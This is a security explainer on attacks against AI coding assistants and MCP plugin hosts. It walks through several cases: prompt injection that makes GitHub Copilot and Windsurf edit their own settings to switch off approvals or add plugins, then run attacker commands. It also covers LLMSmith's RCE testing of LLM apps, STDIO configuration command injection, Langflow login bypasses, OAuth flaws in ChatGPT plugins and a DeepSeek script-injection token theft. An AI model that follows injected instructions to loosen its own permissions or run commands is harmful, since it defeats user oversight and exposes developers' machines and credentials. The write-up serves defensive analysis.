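Johann Rehberger, who found the early ChatGPT plugin attacks, tested Copilot in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Copilot normally needed the user's approval to run a command, but it could create or change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved those changes to disk immediately. One of the files it could change held the editor's settings, including an experimental option that turned off the approval requests.

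In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger shows that instructions hidden in a source file could make Copilot switch off its approvals and then run a command of his choice. He demonstrated this on Windows and macOS, and also made Copilot download a program that gave him remote control of the computer. The flaw is CVE-2025-53773.

In this product, letting the assistant edit files amounted to letting it run commands, because one of the files controlled whether commands needed approval. A developer could reasonably have thought that allowing edits was safer. Argument lists and input checks would not have helped. The assistant must be unable to change the files that define its own permissions, or a person must approve such changes before they take effect. Rehberger warns that other project files matter too, including those that list tasks to run or MCP servers to start. Developers often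 use several assistants in one folder, so one assistant may be able to loosen another's permissions.

Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft told him it was already tracking the problem and released a fix in August. Two other researchers had also found the flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* includes a post by a researcher who claimed in November 2025 to have bypassed the fix and pointed to a further Microsoft patch, CVE-2025-64660. The post gives no details, so it is weak evidence about how complete the first fix was.

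The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, includes an August 2025 assessment that found no exploitation. The record classifies the attack as local, while Snyk classified the attack on aws-mcp-server as a network attack, although both begin when a developer opens a stranger's file on her own machine. Severity scores for these flaws depend partly on such classifications, so small differences between scores mean little.

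GitHub still relies on the user's approval as a safeguard. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, resisted his test attacks better than the other models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably. He expects that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations. The Cursor demonstration gives reason to doubt how well the confirmations protect users, too.

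### Searching whole frameworks for the path

Researchers found these flaws one product at a time. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a tool that searches entire frameworks for them.

LLMSmith starts at a sink, a Python function that can run code or start a program. It finds the files that mention the sink and works out which functions in those files call it. It then finds the callers of those functions, and so on, until it reaches a function that application developers use directly and that accepts outside input. The result is a call chain, a list of functions that connects the developer's entry point to the dangerous operation. Working backwards saves a lot of time because the tool can ignore most of the code. PyCG, a general tool that LLMSmith builds on, had produced nothing for LangChain after 24 hours, while LLMSmith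 analysed all 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds.

A call chain shows only that one function can lead to another. It doesn't show that an attacker's text reaches the last function in usable form, because LLMSmith doesn't track how data changes along the way. The researchers checked this by hand and found that 44 of the 51 chains could run arbitrary code. The paper gives two false positive rates. The 13.7% rate matches the seven chains that could not run arbitrary code, and the 2.0% rate would match a single chain that the tool had put together wrongly.

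The published counts also differ between versions of the paper. The first version reported 13 flaws in six frameworks, and *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) repeats those numbers. The final version, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2024, reports 20 flaws in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allow RCE, and one lets an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of the flaws, and 13 received CVE numbers, six of them with a severity of 9.8.

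The phrase "in 11 frameworks" slightly overstates the count, because the paper's breakdown lists no exploitable flaw for Auto-GPT. LLMSmith found two call chains there, but Auto-GPT ran the model's code in a container, isolated from the rest of the machine. This is evidence for isolation, and it weakens the paper's suggestion that sandboxes may be too heavy for such frameworks. Five of the 20 flaws were in LangChain 0.0.232, which came out well after the llm_math exploit was fixed, so that fix had left other routes to an interpreter open.

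The researchers then tested live applications. They searched GitHub for projects that used the vulnerable functions and had a public website, and they searched two app directories for products with similar descriptions. This gave them 51 applications, which LLMSmith tested in stages:

1. It asked for something simple, to see whether the application worked at all.
2. It asked three questions that a model can hardly answer without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a long number computed from it). Two correct answers counted as a sign that the application ran code. This step was necessary because models sometimes invent the output of a program they never ran.
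3. It tried to run a harmless system command. If that failed, it tried wordings that get around the model's instructions and code that gets around restrictions in the interpreter.
4. It checked whether the server could contact an outside machine, and then whether it would download and run a program.

The attacks succeeded on 17 applications, a third of the sample. Sixteen allowed RCE and one allowed database commands. The researchers had selected applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so this share is weak evidence about LLM applications in general. An attacker who can run one command on an isolated server may achieve little, but a server that can reach the internet can give the attacker lasting control. On local copies of vulnerable applications, the researchers also showed that such an attacker could change the answers other users received and steal their data.

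*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes *ChainFuzzer* as a tool for finding flaws that appear only when an assistant uses several tools in a row. For example, one tool may fetch text written by a stranger and a second may pass it to a shell, so a test of either tool alone could miss the problem.

Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five researchers read the reports and found only 41 that an attacker could not exploit without a language model. Of these, 20 involved code or expressions that the model had generated, seven involved database queries, and another seven involved tool calls. Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% are rated critical. The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for how far this exceeds the share among other flaws in LLM software (15.5 and 28.8 percentage points).

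Ma and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to repair the flaws. The agents did worse on these than on conventional vulnerabilities, and on average 72.3% of their patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. Passing both is hard for a plugin like aws-mcp-server, because deleting its command tool would make it secure but useless. A good repair has to keep the AWS commands that users need and remove the shell that made them dangerous, so someone has to decide which commands users need.

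## How can adding or exposing a plugin server run an attacker's code without the model?

A plugin such as aws-mcp-server runs a command when the model calls it. Many hosts also run a command when they start the plugin, before the model has written anything. An attacker who can choose that startup command doesn't need to influence the model. The same is true of an attacker who can send requests to a plugin server that its operator left open to the internet, or one who gets people to install a malicious plugin.

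### How a host starts a local plugin

Suppose the developer with the failing build wants to add a calendar plugin that runs on her laptop. With the STDIO transport, she adds an entry to the host's configuration. It contains a name for the plugin, the program to start and the arguments to give that program. The program is often Python, or npx, a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. The host then works through these steps:

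1. It passes the program's name and arguments to the MCP software development kit (SDK), the library that developers use to build hosts and plugins.
2. The SDK asks the operating system to start the program under the developer's user account.
3. The host sends the program an MCP message through its standard input, the channel through which a program receives text, and waits for a reply on its standard output.
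4. If a valid reply arrives, the host asks for the plugin's list of tools. If not, it reports an error.

The only check comes after the program has started. If the entry named a program that deletes files, the host would report that the plugin had failed to start, but the files would already be gone. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this behaviour in Anthropic's official SDKs and reports that it is the same in every programming language they support.

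The steps can't simply be reversed, because a program has to be running before it can respond. A valid response would also prove little about whether the program is safe, since an attacker can write one that implements MCP correctly and also steals passwords.

A configuration entry is dangerous when it can come from a web form, another user or someone else's file, because whoever supplies it chooses a program that the developer's computer then runs. It isn't a problem when the developer writes the entry herself, because she could already run the same command in a terminal.

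Avoiding the shell fixed aws-mcp-server, but it doesn't help here. The STDIO transport already takes the program and its arguments separately, but the attacker chooses the program and so doesn't need to inject a second command.

### When a stranger can write the entry

OX Security, which sells software security tools, disclosed a series of these flaws in April 2026. Its researchers started with GPT Researcher, an open-source assistant whose users can add a plugin by entering a command on a web page. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first suspected a LangChain library that GPT Researcher uses to connect to plugins, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's underlying SDK. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* covers 14 named products and three unnamed ones.

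In most of the products, the weak point is a settings page. Langflow, an IBM-owned program for building AI agents in a visual editor, lets users add plugins there, including STDIO plugins. An attacker who can reach the page can add one with any command, and the server runs it. Some products require an account first, but that doesn't always stop an attacker, since Bisheng, for example, lets anyone register.

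A server can be at risk even if it runs only on the user's own computer. OX Security found that a web page could trigger a command in a local copy of GPT Researcher when the user visited it, which could give the attacker remote control of the machine. A firewall that blocks outside connections may not stop this, because the user's browser is already behind the firewall.

The settings pages of Letta and DocsGPT offered only plugins that run elsewhere and communicate over the network, but Letta's source code still accepted STDIO. OX Security's researchers logged in to Letta, filled in the form for a network plugin, and intercepted their own browser's request. They changed the transport to STDIO, added a command and sent the request on, and Letta's production server ran the command.

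OX's summary calls the DocsGPT version of this a "MITM" (man-in-the-middle) attack, which normally means that an attacker sits between a victim and a server. Here the attackers altered their own request, as anyone can with free tools, rather than a victim's traffic, so encrypting the connection would not have prevented the attack. The server itself must reject STDIO, whatever options the form offers.

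OX reports running commands on six live services, including Letta. The advisory also names DocsGPT's production servers as affected. Companies had therefore put the flaw into products with real customers, but the six cases don't show how much an attacker could have reached on each service. Some vendors told OX that they run such code in an isolated environment, away from other users' data. OX accepts that this can be true, but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

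### Why filtering the command fails

Flowise, another program for building AI agents, already had defenses against this attack. It allowed only a few programs, including npx, and removed special characters from the input. OX got past these defenses in one step by having Flowise start npx with an option that runs a command supplied as an argument. Upsonic, an agent framework, had a similar list and the same weakness.

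Blocking that one option would leave other ways to run code. npx downloads and runs packages, so an attacker could publish a package and request it by name. Python can also run whatever file or code its arguments specify. A list of approved programs therefore gives little protection if those programs can run any code.

IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, a bulletin from July 2026, describes a similar problem in Langflow plugins that run in Docker, a common tool for isolating programs in containers. Langflow filtered out some dangerous Docker arguments but missed others, so a logged-in attacker could get around the isolation by choosing settings that connected a container to the server's own files, then read or change them.

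A safer design lets users choose a plugin but not a command. The Python below shows the idea for a service with two plugins (it is an illustration, not code from any of these products):

```python
from mcp import StdioServerParameters

PLUGINS = {
    "calendar": ("python", ["/srv/plugins/calendar_server.py"]),
    "tickets": ("python", ["/srv/plugins/ticket_server.py"]),
}

def parameters_for(choice):
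    if choice not in PLUGINS:
        raise ValueError("unknown plugin")
    command, args = PLUGINS[choice]
    return StdioServerParameters(command=command, args=args)
```

A user can send only the word "calendar" or "tickets". The operator wrote the commands in advance, so an altered network request can't introduce a new one. This works only if outsiders can't change the command list or the two plugin files. The drawback is that users can no longer add their own plugins.

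### When the assistant writes the entry

OX's Windsurf attack does involve the model, but only to change the configuration. Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the assistant could edit the file that lists its plugins. The attack resembles the one on GitHub Copilot, in which the assistant switched off its own approval requests:

1. The victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks harmless.
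2. When Windsurf itself requests the page, the site returns different content, with instructions for the assistant.
3. The assistant adds a new STDIO plugin to its configuration file.
4. Windsurf starts the plugin and runs the attacker's command on the victim's computer.

The victim of this attack has to visit a page and copy a prompt, although OX calls it "zero-click". The term is accurate for what happens afterwards, because Windsurf runs the command without asking for approval. In its summary, OX also gives the editor Cursor as an example of zero-click injection, but in its advisory and FAQ it says that only Windsurf needed no user interaction. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all asked the user at least once.

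Their makers therefore didn't count the behaviour as a vulnerability. But according to OX Security, the user may approve the change without knowing what it contains. As with Copilot, permission to edit a settings file is in effect permission to run a program. A host could make the choice clearer by showing the full command and asking for separate approval before it first starts a plugin.

### Which products have a repair?

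The table combines OX's advisory with the list of fixes in OX's main report, so it may not include newer fixes.

| Product | How an attacker supplies the command | CVE | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Settings page; the server gives any visitor a login token | None assigned | None listed |
| GPT Researcher | Settings page without login, or a web page the user visits | CVE-2025-65720 | None listed |
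| LiteLLM | Plugin configuration, with an account | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | Plugin configuration | CVE-2026-30624 | None listed |
| LangBot | Plugin configuration, with an account | CVE-2026-54449 | None listed |
| Fay | Settings page without login | CVE-2026-30618 | None listed |
| Bisheng | Settings page; anyone can register | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched, according to the main report |
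| Jaaz | Request over the network | CVE-2026-30616 | None listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | Settings page without login | CVE-2026-30617 | None listed |
| Upsonic | Options of a permitted program | CVE-2026-30625 | A warning to users |
| Flowise | Options of a permitted program | CVE-2026-40933 | Unclear |
| Windsurf | Injected instructions that edit the configuration | CVE-2026-30615 | None listed |
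| DocsGPT | Altered network request | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |
| Letta | Altered network request, with an account | None assigned | Hosted service patched |

OX Security's main report lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, and The Hacker News repeats this error. The advisory lists CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz, which is almost certainly right because it falls between the numbers for Windsurf and Langchain-Chatchat. Anyone who looks up CVE-2026-33224 to check on Jaaz may find Bisheng's patch and wrongly conclude that Jaaz is safe.

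The main report marks Bisheng as patched, but the advisory lists all versions as affected, with a note that this will be updated. The fix for Letta covers the company's own website, so people who run the open-source version on their own servers can't assume they have it.

OX reported a flaw in Langflow on January 11, 2026, and received its first direct acknowledgement on March 18. In July, IBM published CVE-2026-17623, a flaw that lets a logged-in attacker run commands because Langflow didn't properly check the command field of a plugin's configuration. Version 1.11.0 fixes it. IBM's description closely matches OX's, although IBM doesn't credit OX. Pentest-Tools, which sells vulnerability scanners, lists another CVE, CVE-2026-105740, for running commands through MCP's STDIO transport in Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0. That record dates from October 5, 2026, and may describe the same flaw.

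IBM rates CVE-2026-17623 as an attack that needs an account, while OX says its attack needs none. Both descriptions make sense because adding a plugin requires a login token, but Langflow would give one to any visitor who requested it.

### Is this a flaw in MCP?

OX argues that Anthropic made one unsafe design choice, which every developer who builds on the SDK inherits without warning. OX asked Anthropic to change the SDK, but Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was expected. LangChain gave the same answer about its own library.

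Anthropic said in a statement quoted by ITPro that this isn't a valid vulnerability because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". That is reasonable for a coding assistant that asks before it edits its configuration, but it doesn't apply to the attacks on Langflow or Letta, where the attacker is the user who fills in the form and nobody asks the operator for permission.

Anthropic's second argument, that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to the SDK, does cover those products. Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO connections. The SDK receives the name of a program and starts it. It cannot check whether that name came from the computer's owner or from a stranger on the internet, but the developer who built the settings page could have known.

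A reader commenting on Hackaday's article about the dispute similarly argues that someone could configure the Apache web server to run a destructive command whenever a visitor requests a page, and nobody would blame the web's protocol for that. Another reader objects that Apache doesn't come configured this way and usually runs with limited permissions. The comparison is still a reasonable defense of the SDK, since almost any program that starts other programs would be dangerous if strangers could configure it. It is a much weaker defense of the products, because few people who run a web server would let visitors edit its configuration.

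Hackaday's article is more critical of Anthropic and describes the problem as a lack of input sanitisation, which means removing the dangerous parts of what a user types. That description is slightly misleading, because a malicious entry can be an ordinary program name with ordinary arguments, so there may be nothing to remove. Flowise sanitised its input, and the attack still worked.

OX Security's best evidence is that the same mistake keeps happening. Besides its own findings, it lists five earlier reports by other people, including one about Cursor and one about MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596), a tool that developers use to test plugin servers. A function that this many teams misuse is worth changing so that the danger is harder to miss. One of OX's proposals is a small change that would require developers to switch on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before the SDK accepted arbitrary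 commands.

However, OX probably overstates how much a change would achieve. Its main report claims that a patch to the SDK would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users", but existing products would have received the patch only once their developers had moved to the new SDK. The developers of a product like Langflow might also have switched on the unsafe setting, because the feature was meant to let users add their own plugins. OX's other suggestion, a list of permitted commands, could fail as Flowise's list did if it permitted npx or Python with any arguments. A list of complete commands would be much safer, but it would make it harder for developers to try out plugins they had just written.

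OX also has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that looks for this pattern in code. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances depends on how people have set up their software, not just on the SDK.

The vulnerability belongs to the product that lets a stranger write the command. The responses so far fit this view. LiteLLM and DocsGPT changed their own software, and IBM published the problem in Langflow's command field as a Langflow flaw. Still, a better SDK would have prevented some of these mistakes, and Anthropic gives this point little weight in its answer.

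### Servers that strangers can reach

The STDIO flaws concern how a host starts a plugin. Langflow can act as a plugin server as well as a host, offering its own functions as tools to other hosts and to anyone else who can reach it and has sufficient rights.

IBM disclosed two such flaws in Langflow on October 28, 2026, both rated 9.8 and both present in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, describes how an attacker could combine them:

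1. The attacker sends a request to Langflow's automatic login, a feature meant to save people time on their own computers. Langflow returns an administrator session without asking for a password (CVE-2026-93680).
2. With that session, the attacker connects to Langflow's MCP interface and asks for its list of tools. Some of them create and run flows, the step-by-step programs that people build in Langflow.
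3. The attacker creates a flow that contains a custom component, which is a piece of Python code.
4. Langflow runs the flow, and the attacker's code runs on the server (CVE-2026-110186).

Running Python in a custom component is a normal feature of Langflow. Administrators need it, so the main failure is that a stranger could become an administrator.

Public evidence is stronger for getting past the login and listing the tools than for running code. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) describes a public module for Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, that does the first two but doesn't run code. Trent calls code execution the logical next step. IBM's rating and the tools' ability to create and run flows support this view. As of early November, neither source knew of any real attacks using these two flaws.

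OX's attack on Langflow had already used automatic login to get a token, and in July IBM gave the feature its own CVE number, CVE-2026-9103. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) reports that Langflow by default issued long-lasting administrator tokens to anyone who could reach it, and lists version 1.10.1 as the fix. But Trent writes that earlier fixes had only shortened the tokens' lifetime, and that strangers could still get one. A short-lived token is enough for this attack because creating and running a flow takes little time.

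Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default in the official packages. Operators who have never used a password may lock themselves out unless they set up password login before upgrading. IBM offers no workaround for those who can't upgrade. Switching off automatic login should block the route Trent describes, but IBM hasn't presented this as a full repair, so operators shouldn't rely on it alone. If a server was open to the internet, KIberblick recommends treating all keys stored on it as stolen and replacing them all, because upgrading doesn't cancel keys an attacker has already copied.

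A login requirement can also be missing on purpose. Langflow lets people publish a flow so that anyone can run it without an account. In CVE-2026-33017, which became public in March 2026, the endpoint for running a public flow also accepted a replacement flow from the visitor, and the server ran any Python in it without isolation. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) quotes Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, explaining that requiring a password would break public flows. His solution was to stop accepting flows from visitors and run only the version stored on the server. Letta needed a similar correction, because its server also relied on a part of the request that the user should never have controlled.

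Attackers soon used CVE-2026-33017 to collect passwords and keys from servers' settings and databases. These servers are attractive targets because a program that builds AI agents has to store credentials for everything its agents use, such as model providers, cloud accounts and company databases. An attacker who compromises one server can therefore get into many other systems.

Code execution is sometimes less useful to an attacker than another flaw. CVE-2026-55255 let any logged-in Langflow user run another user's flow by supplying its ID number. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), this adds nothing on a server with a single owner, where CVE-2026-33017 already gives the attacker everything. But a shared service may run each customer's code in its own isolated environment, which confines an attacker who runs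 code there. If the attacker runs another customer's flow instead, the service uses that customer's credentials on the attacker's behalf, which makes Langflow a confused deputy. The security company Sysdig saw an attacker do this and prompt the flows to reveal their keys.

A server flaw can also give an attacker a way to use the STDIO transport. In CVE-2026-9077, a logged-in attacker could bypass a restriction that allowed only local access and write plugin entries into the configuration files of code editors on the computer running Langflow. IBM's bulletin doesn't describe what would happen next, but if an editor later started the new plugin without asking the user, it would run a command chosen by the attacker.

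### Plugins that are hostile from the start

An attacker who can't reach a configuration file may be able to persuade its owner to change it. A STDIO plugin is a program, so anyone who installs a hostile one and lets the host start it has run the attacker's code. This doesn't require a flaw in any product. The plugin could offer a working calendar tool while copying the developer's saved passwords in the background.

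People find plugins in registries, which are public catalogues of MCP servers. OX Security tested 11 of them with a trial malicious package, and nine accepted it. This is good evidence that many registries did little to keep such a package out, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed it. A listing does no harm by itself, and a plugin with an unfamiliar name may attract nobody, so attackers can improve their chances by choosing a name that differs by a letter or two from a popular plugin's.

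OX advises people to install plugins only from verified sources, such as GitHub's official MCP registry. This makes it harder to impersonate a known developer, but it helps less if that developer later turns hostile or loses control of their account. An entry that starts a plugin through npx may fetch a newer release without the user noticing, so Trent recommends naming an exact version.

A remote plugin is less likely to run an attacker's code on the developer's laptop, because the plugin's own code runs on its maker's server. If she connects to a hostile remote calendar plugin, it can misuse the data and credentials she gives it and return text that steers her assistant, but it needs another plugin or a flaw in the host to run a program on her laptop. A local plugin is already running there when the host shows its first approval box for a tool call, so she has to decide whether to trust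 its maker before any box appears.

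## How do attackers take over the account behind an AI session?

Users hand their credentials to a hostile plugin themselves. Other attackers have to steal them, usually by looking for a mistake in how the host, the plugin and the service pass credentials to each other. Sometimes the mistake is easy to find, as with Langflow's automatic login. An attacker with a valid token doesn't need to run code on the victim's laptop or get any text past the model.

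### A correct OAuth connection

Suppose the developer with the failing build connects her assistant to a remote repository plugin. The host needs an access token, which it gets from an authorization server, the server behind the sign-in page. A correct connection works like this:

1. The host creates a long random value, called the state value, and stores it with her browser session. It also creates a second secret for a check called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).
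2. The host sends her browser to the authorization server. The request names the host, the plugin server, the scopes and the redirect address, which is where the answer should go. It also contains the state value and a hash of the PKCE secret. Nobody can work out the secret from the hash.
3. The authorization server checks that the host has registered this redirect address. The developer signs in and approves the scopes.
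4. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code and the state value.
5. The host checks that the state value is the one it stored for this browser. It then sends the code and the PKCE secret straight to the authorization server.
6. The authorization server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 2, and returns an access token. The token's audience is the plugin server, and its scopes are the ones she approved.
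7. The plugin server checks the token's audience and scopes whenever the host presents it.

Each check ties the connection to a particular person, program or purpose, and an attacker can exploit any that is missing.

| Check | What it ties together | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| State value | The answer and the browser that started the connection | An attacker completes their own connection in the victim's account |
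| Sign-in | The code and the person it represents | An attacker gets a code for someone else |
| Redirect address | The code and the host that asked for it | The code goes to the attacker |
| PKCE | The code and the program that started the connection | Whoever intercepts the code can use it |
| Audience | The token and one server | A token stolen from one plugin works at another |
| Scopes | The token and the permitted actions | A stolen token can do anything the user can |

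Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) makes the redirect, PKCE and audience checks mandatory, but only recommends the state check and short-lived access tokens. A host must refuse to connect if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE. The host must also name the plugin server when it requests a token, but unless the authorization server supports this, the token isn't limited to that plugin server.

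These rules don't cover every plugin. According to the Model Context Protocol's authorization page, authorization is optional in MCP, and plugins that use the STDIO transport should take their credentials from the local environment instead. Malicious code on the developer's laptop may therefore be able to copy those credentials without defeating any of these checks.

### Three flaws in ChatGPT's first plugins

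*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes three ways that the security company Salt Security found to get around such checks in the ChatGPT plugins of 2023. Salt reported one to OpenAI in July 2023 and the other two to plugin companies that September. It published all three in March 2024, after the companies had fixed them.

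The flaw in ChatGPT itself concerned the state value. When a user installed a plugin that needed a login, ChatGPT sent the user's browser to the plugin's website. The user approved the connection there, and the website sent the browser back to ChatGPT with a code. ChatGPT installed the plugin as soon as it received the code. It did use a state value, but the value wasn't random and an attacker could guess it. The attack had four steps:

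1. The attacker writes a plugin that tells ChatGPT to forward almost everything in the conversation to it.
2. The attacker starts to install the plugin, approves the connection, and keeps the final link instead of opening it.
3. The attacker sends the link to the victim. It leads to OpenAI's real website, so it looks trustworthy.
4. The victim clicks the link, and ChatGPT installs the plugin without asking for confirmation.

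The plugin could then receive the victim's messages, including any passwords in them. ChatGPT has connected the victim's conversations to the attacker's account with the plugin. The attacker never holds the victim's credentials, so this isn't quite an account takeover.

The repair is for the host to accept a code only from a browser that started a connection. The Python below shows the check (it is an illustration, not OpenAI's code, and `exchange_code` stands for the request in step 5 of the correct connection):

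```python
import hmac

def finish_connection(browser_session, answer):
    pending = browser_session.pop("pending_connection", None)
    if pending is None:
        raise ValueError("this browser did not start a connection")
    if not hmac.compare_digest(pending["state"], answer.get("state", "")):
        raise ValueError("wrong state value")
    if "iss" in answer and answer["iss"] != pending["issuer"]:
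        raise ValueError("wrong authorization server")
    return exchange_code(answer["code"], pending["pkce_secret"],
                         pending["resource"])
```

The victim's browser has no pending connection, so the function stops at the first check. The function also deletes the stored state value as soon as it reads it, so nobody can use the value twice.

PKCE would be a poor substitute for checking the state value, because the authorization server checks the PKCE secret, and in this attack the attacker runs that server and can skip the check. The host checks the state value itself. MCP recommends this check but doesn't require it, which leaves a gap for hosts that let users add plugins from unknown makers.

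The flaw in PluginLab, a framework for building ChatGPT plugins, was more serious because the victim didn't have to click anything. One plugin built with it, AskTheCode, answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories. It created an account for each user and stored their GitHub credentials there. During installation, the user's browser requested a code from PluginLab and sent a member ID to identify the account. PluginLab never checked that the request came from that member.

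The member ID was a hash of the user's email address, so anyone who knew the address could calculate it. An attacker could install AskTheCode in their own ChatGPT account, replace their member ID with the victim's, and receive a code for the victim's account. The attacker could then ask ChatGPT to list the victim's private repositories and read the files. The researchers demonstrated this on a test account.

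The attack worked only on people who had already connected AskTheCode to GitHub, and it gave the attacker only the access that AskTheCode had. But dozens of other plugins used PluginLab and had the same flaw. Checks on the state value, the redirect address and PKCE would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker had started a genuine installation. The server should have taken the user's identity from the login and ignored any ID that the browser supplied.

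PluginLab said it investigated and found that nobody had used the flaw to get user data. TechTarget reports that Salt's researchers also saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Charts by Kesem AI, another plugin, didn't check the redirect address. An attacker could send the victim a link to Kesem AI's real login page with the attacker's own website as the redirect address. When the victim clicked the link, Kesem AI sent the code to the attacker, who could use it to take over the victim's plugin account. PKCE alone might not have prevented this, because the attacker could start an installation in their own ChatGPT account and put the hash from that installation into the victim's link. ChatGPT would then later supply the matching secret.

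Salt found the same flaw in several other plugins. Some checked only the domain of the redirect address. This didn't protect ChatGPT plugins, because they all used OpenAI's domain and differed only in the path. An attacker could substitute their own plugin's path, and ChatGPT would deliver the authorization code there. This is why MCP requires the entire redirect address to match exactly.

Carmel partly blames OpenAI, whose documentation explained the login process to developers without stressing the redirect check. Custom GPTs replaced these plugins in 2024. Carmel considers them a major improvement, partly because ChatGPT warned users when it sent data to an outside company, but adds that Salt had found a vulnerability in several of them too.

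### A session token that the chat page could read

OAuth checks protect a token while the host is getting it, but they do little to protect a login token that the host's own web page exposes to an attacker.

In 2024, Johann Rehberger tested DeepSeek's AI chat website. He asked the model for a list of strings that testers use to find cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run a script inside someone else's web page. One of the strings ran in his browser because the chat page had inserted the model's reply as active page content instead of plain text.

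Rehberger then looked for something worth stealing. As he explains in Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, DeepSeek kept the user's session token in the browser's local storage, which scripts on the page can read. Anyone who held that token could take over the user's session. His full attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker writes a text file with instructions for the model and gets the victim to upload it to DeepSeek, for example for analysis.
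2. The instructions make the model decode a piece of text and write out the result, which contains a script. The encoding makes it less likely that the model or a filter will recognise the script and refuse it.
3. The chat page runs the script in the victim's browser.
4. The script reads the session token.

Rehberger's script only displayed the token on his own screen, but a script that can read a token can usually also send it to another server, so this was close to a complete account takeover. He reported the flaw through the app's contact form, and DeepSeek fixed it a day later.

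The sink here is the browser page, and the main fix is to display the model's reply as text or remove any active content from it. Storing the token in a cookie that scripts can't read would also make it harder to steal, but a malicious script could still send requests from the victim's open page, letting the attacker control the session without stealing the token.

Some products need to run pages that the model has written, such as a small game or a chart. A later vulnerability record, Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-26210*, rates script execution in DeepSeek at 8.8 out of 10 but notes that some people consider it intended behaviour. The scripts run on a separate domain, and browsers keep the storage of different sites apart, so they should not be able to read a token stored by the chat page. If they can't, the separate domain is a sensible design and the score overstates the danger.

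Other testers describe similar combinations of model and website flaws. In one test, the security company Quarkslab used several such flaws to get from an ordinary account to an administrator's. In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, ferreiraklet reports that a company's chatbot gave away users' tokens when they asked it a normal question. ferreiraklet doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the claim.

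### Tokens that work at the wrong server

A plugin server often needs to contact another service. The repository plugin, for example, receives the developer's request and passes it to the company that stores her code. The easiest way to build this is to forward the token that came from the host. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

Suppose a developer's calendar plugin and repository plugin accept tokens from the same authorization server. An attacker breaks into the calendar plugin's server and copies the developer's token. If the repository plugin doesn't check the token's audience, it accepts the token and gives the attacker access to the developer's code. If the repository plugin also forwards the token, the service behind it may treat the token as already checked.

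Forwarding also makes an attack harder to investigate, because the service's logs may show requests as coming from another identity instead of the plugin that sent them. A client that can use its token directly at the service can also avoid any limits the plugin enforces.

Under MCP's audience rule, the repository plugin would have to reject the calendar token and get a separate token for each other service it needs. An attacker who broke into the plugin could still copy the separate tokens it stored, so the rule limits the damage from a break-in but doesn't prevent one.

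### Consent that an attacker can reuse

The same guidance describes an attack on plugin servers that act as a go-between, or proxy, for many hosts and one outside service. The outside service knows the proxy as a single program with a single ID. The proxy, however, lets any new host register with it automatically. An attacker can use the difference to get past the consent screen:

1. The developer connects her usual host to the service through the proxy. She approves the proxy on the service's consent screen, and the service stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
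2. The attacker registers a host of their own with the proxy and gives their own website as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends her a link that starts a connection for this new host.
4. She clicks it. The service recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen and sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
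6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the service as the developer.

The proxy is a confused deputy because it uses the user's permission on behalf of someone the user never approved. Exact matching of the redirect address doesn't stop the attack, since the attacker registered that address properly. PKCE doesn't stop it either, because the attacker started the connection and so has the secret.

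The developer has not consented to the new host. MCP requires the proxy to show its own consent page for each host before it contacts the outside service. The page must name the host and show the scopes and the redirect address. The proxy must set its state cookie only after the developer approves, because otherwise an attacker can send her a link that skips the page.

This adds a click for honest users, and it relies on people noticing an unfamiliar name or address. The newest MCP revision is meant to make names more reliable by moving away from automatic registration. Hosts will instead identify themselves with a document published at a web address. But the document can't prove the identity of a program on the user's computer, because any local program can claim a local redirect address. MCP recommends an extra warning in these cases.

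The new revision also addresses mix-up attacks. A host with many plugins may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the host send it an authorization code issued by an honest server. Authorization servers should now name themselves in their responses, and hosts must check the name if it is there, as the third check in the Python above does. The check doesn't help if the server leaves out its name or, according to the Model Context Protocol's specification, if the host learned the expected name from an unreliable source.

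### Session IDs that an attacker can guess

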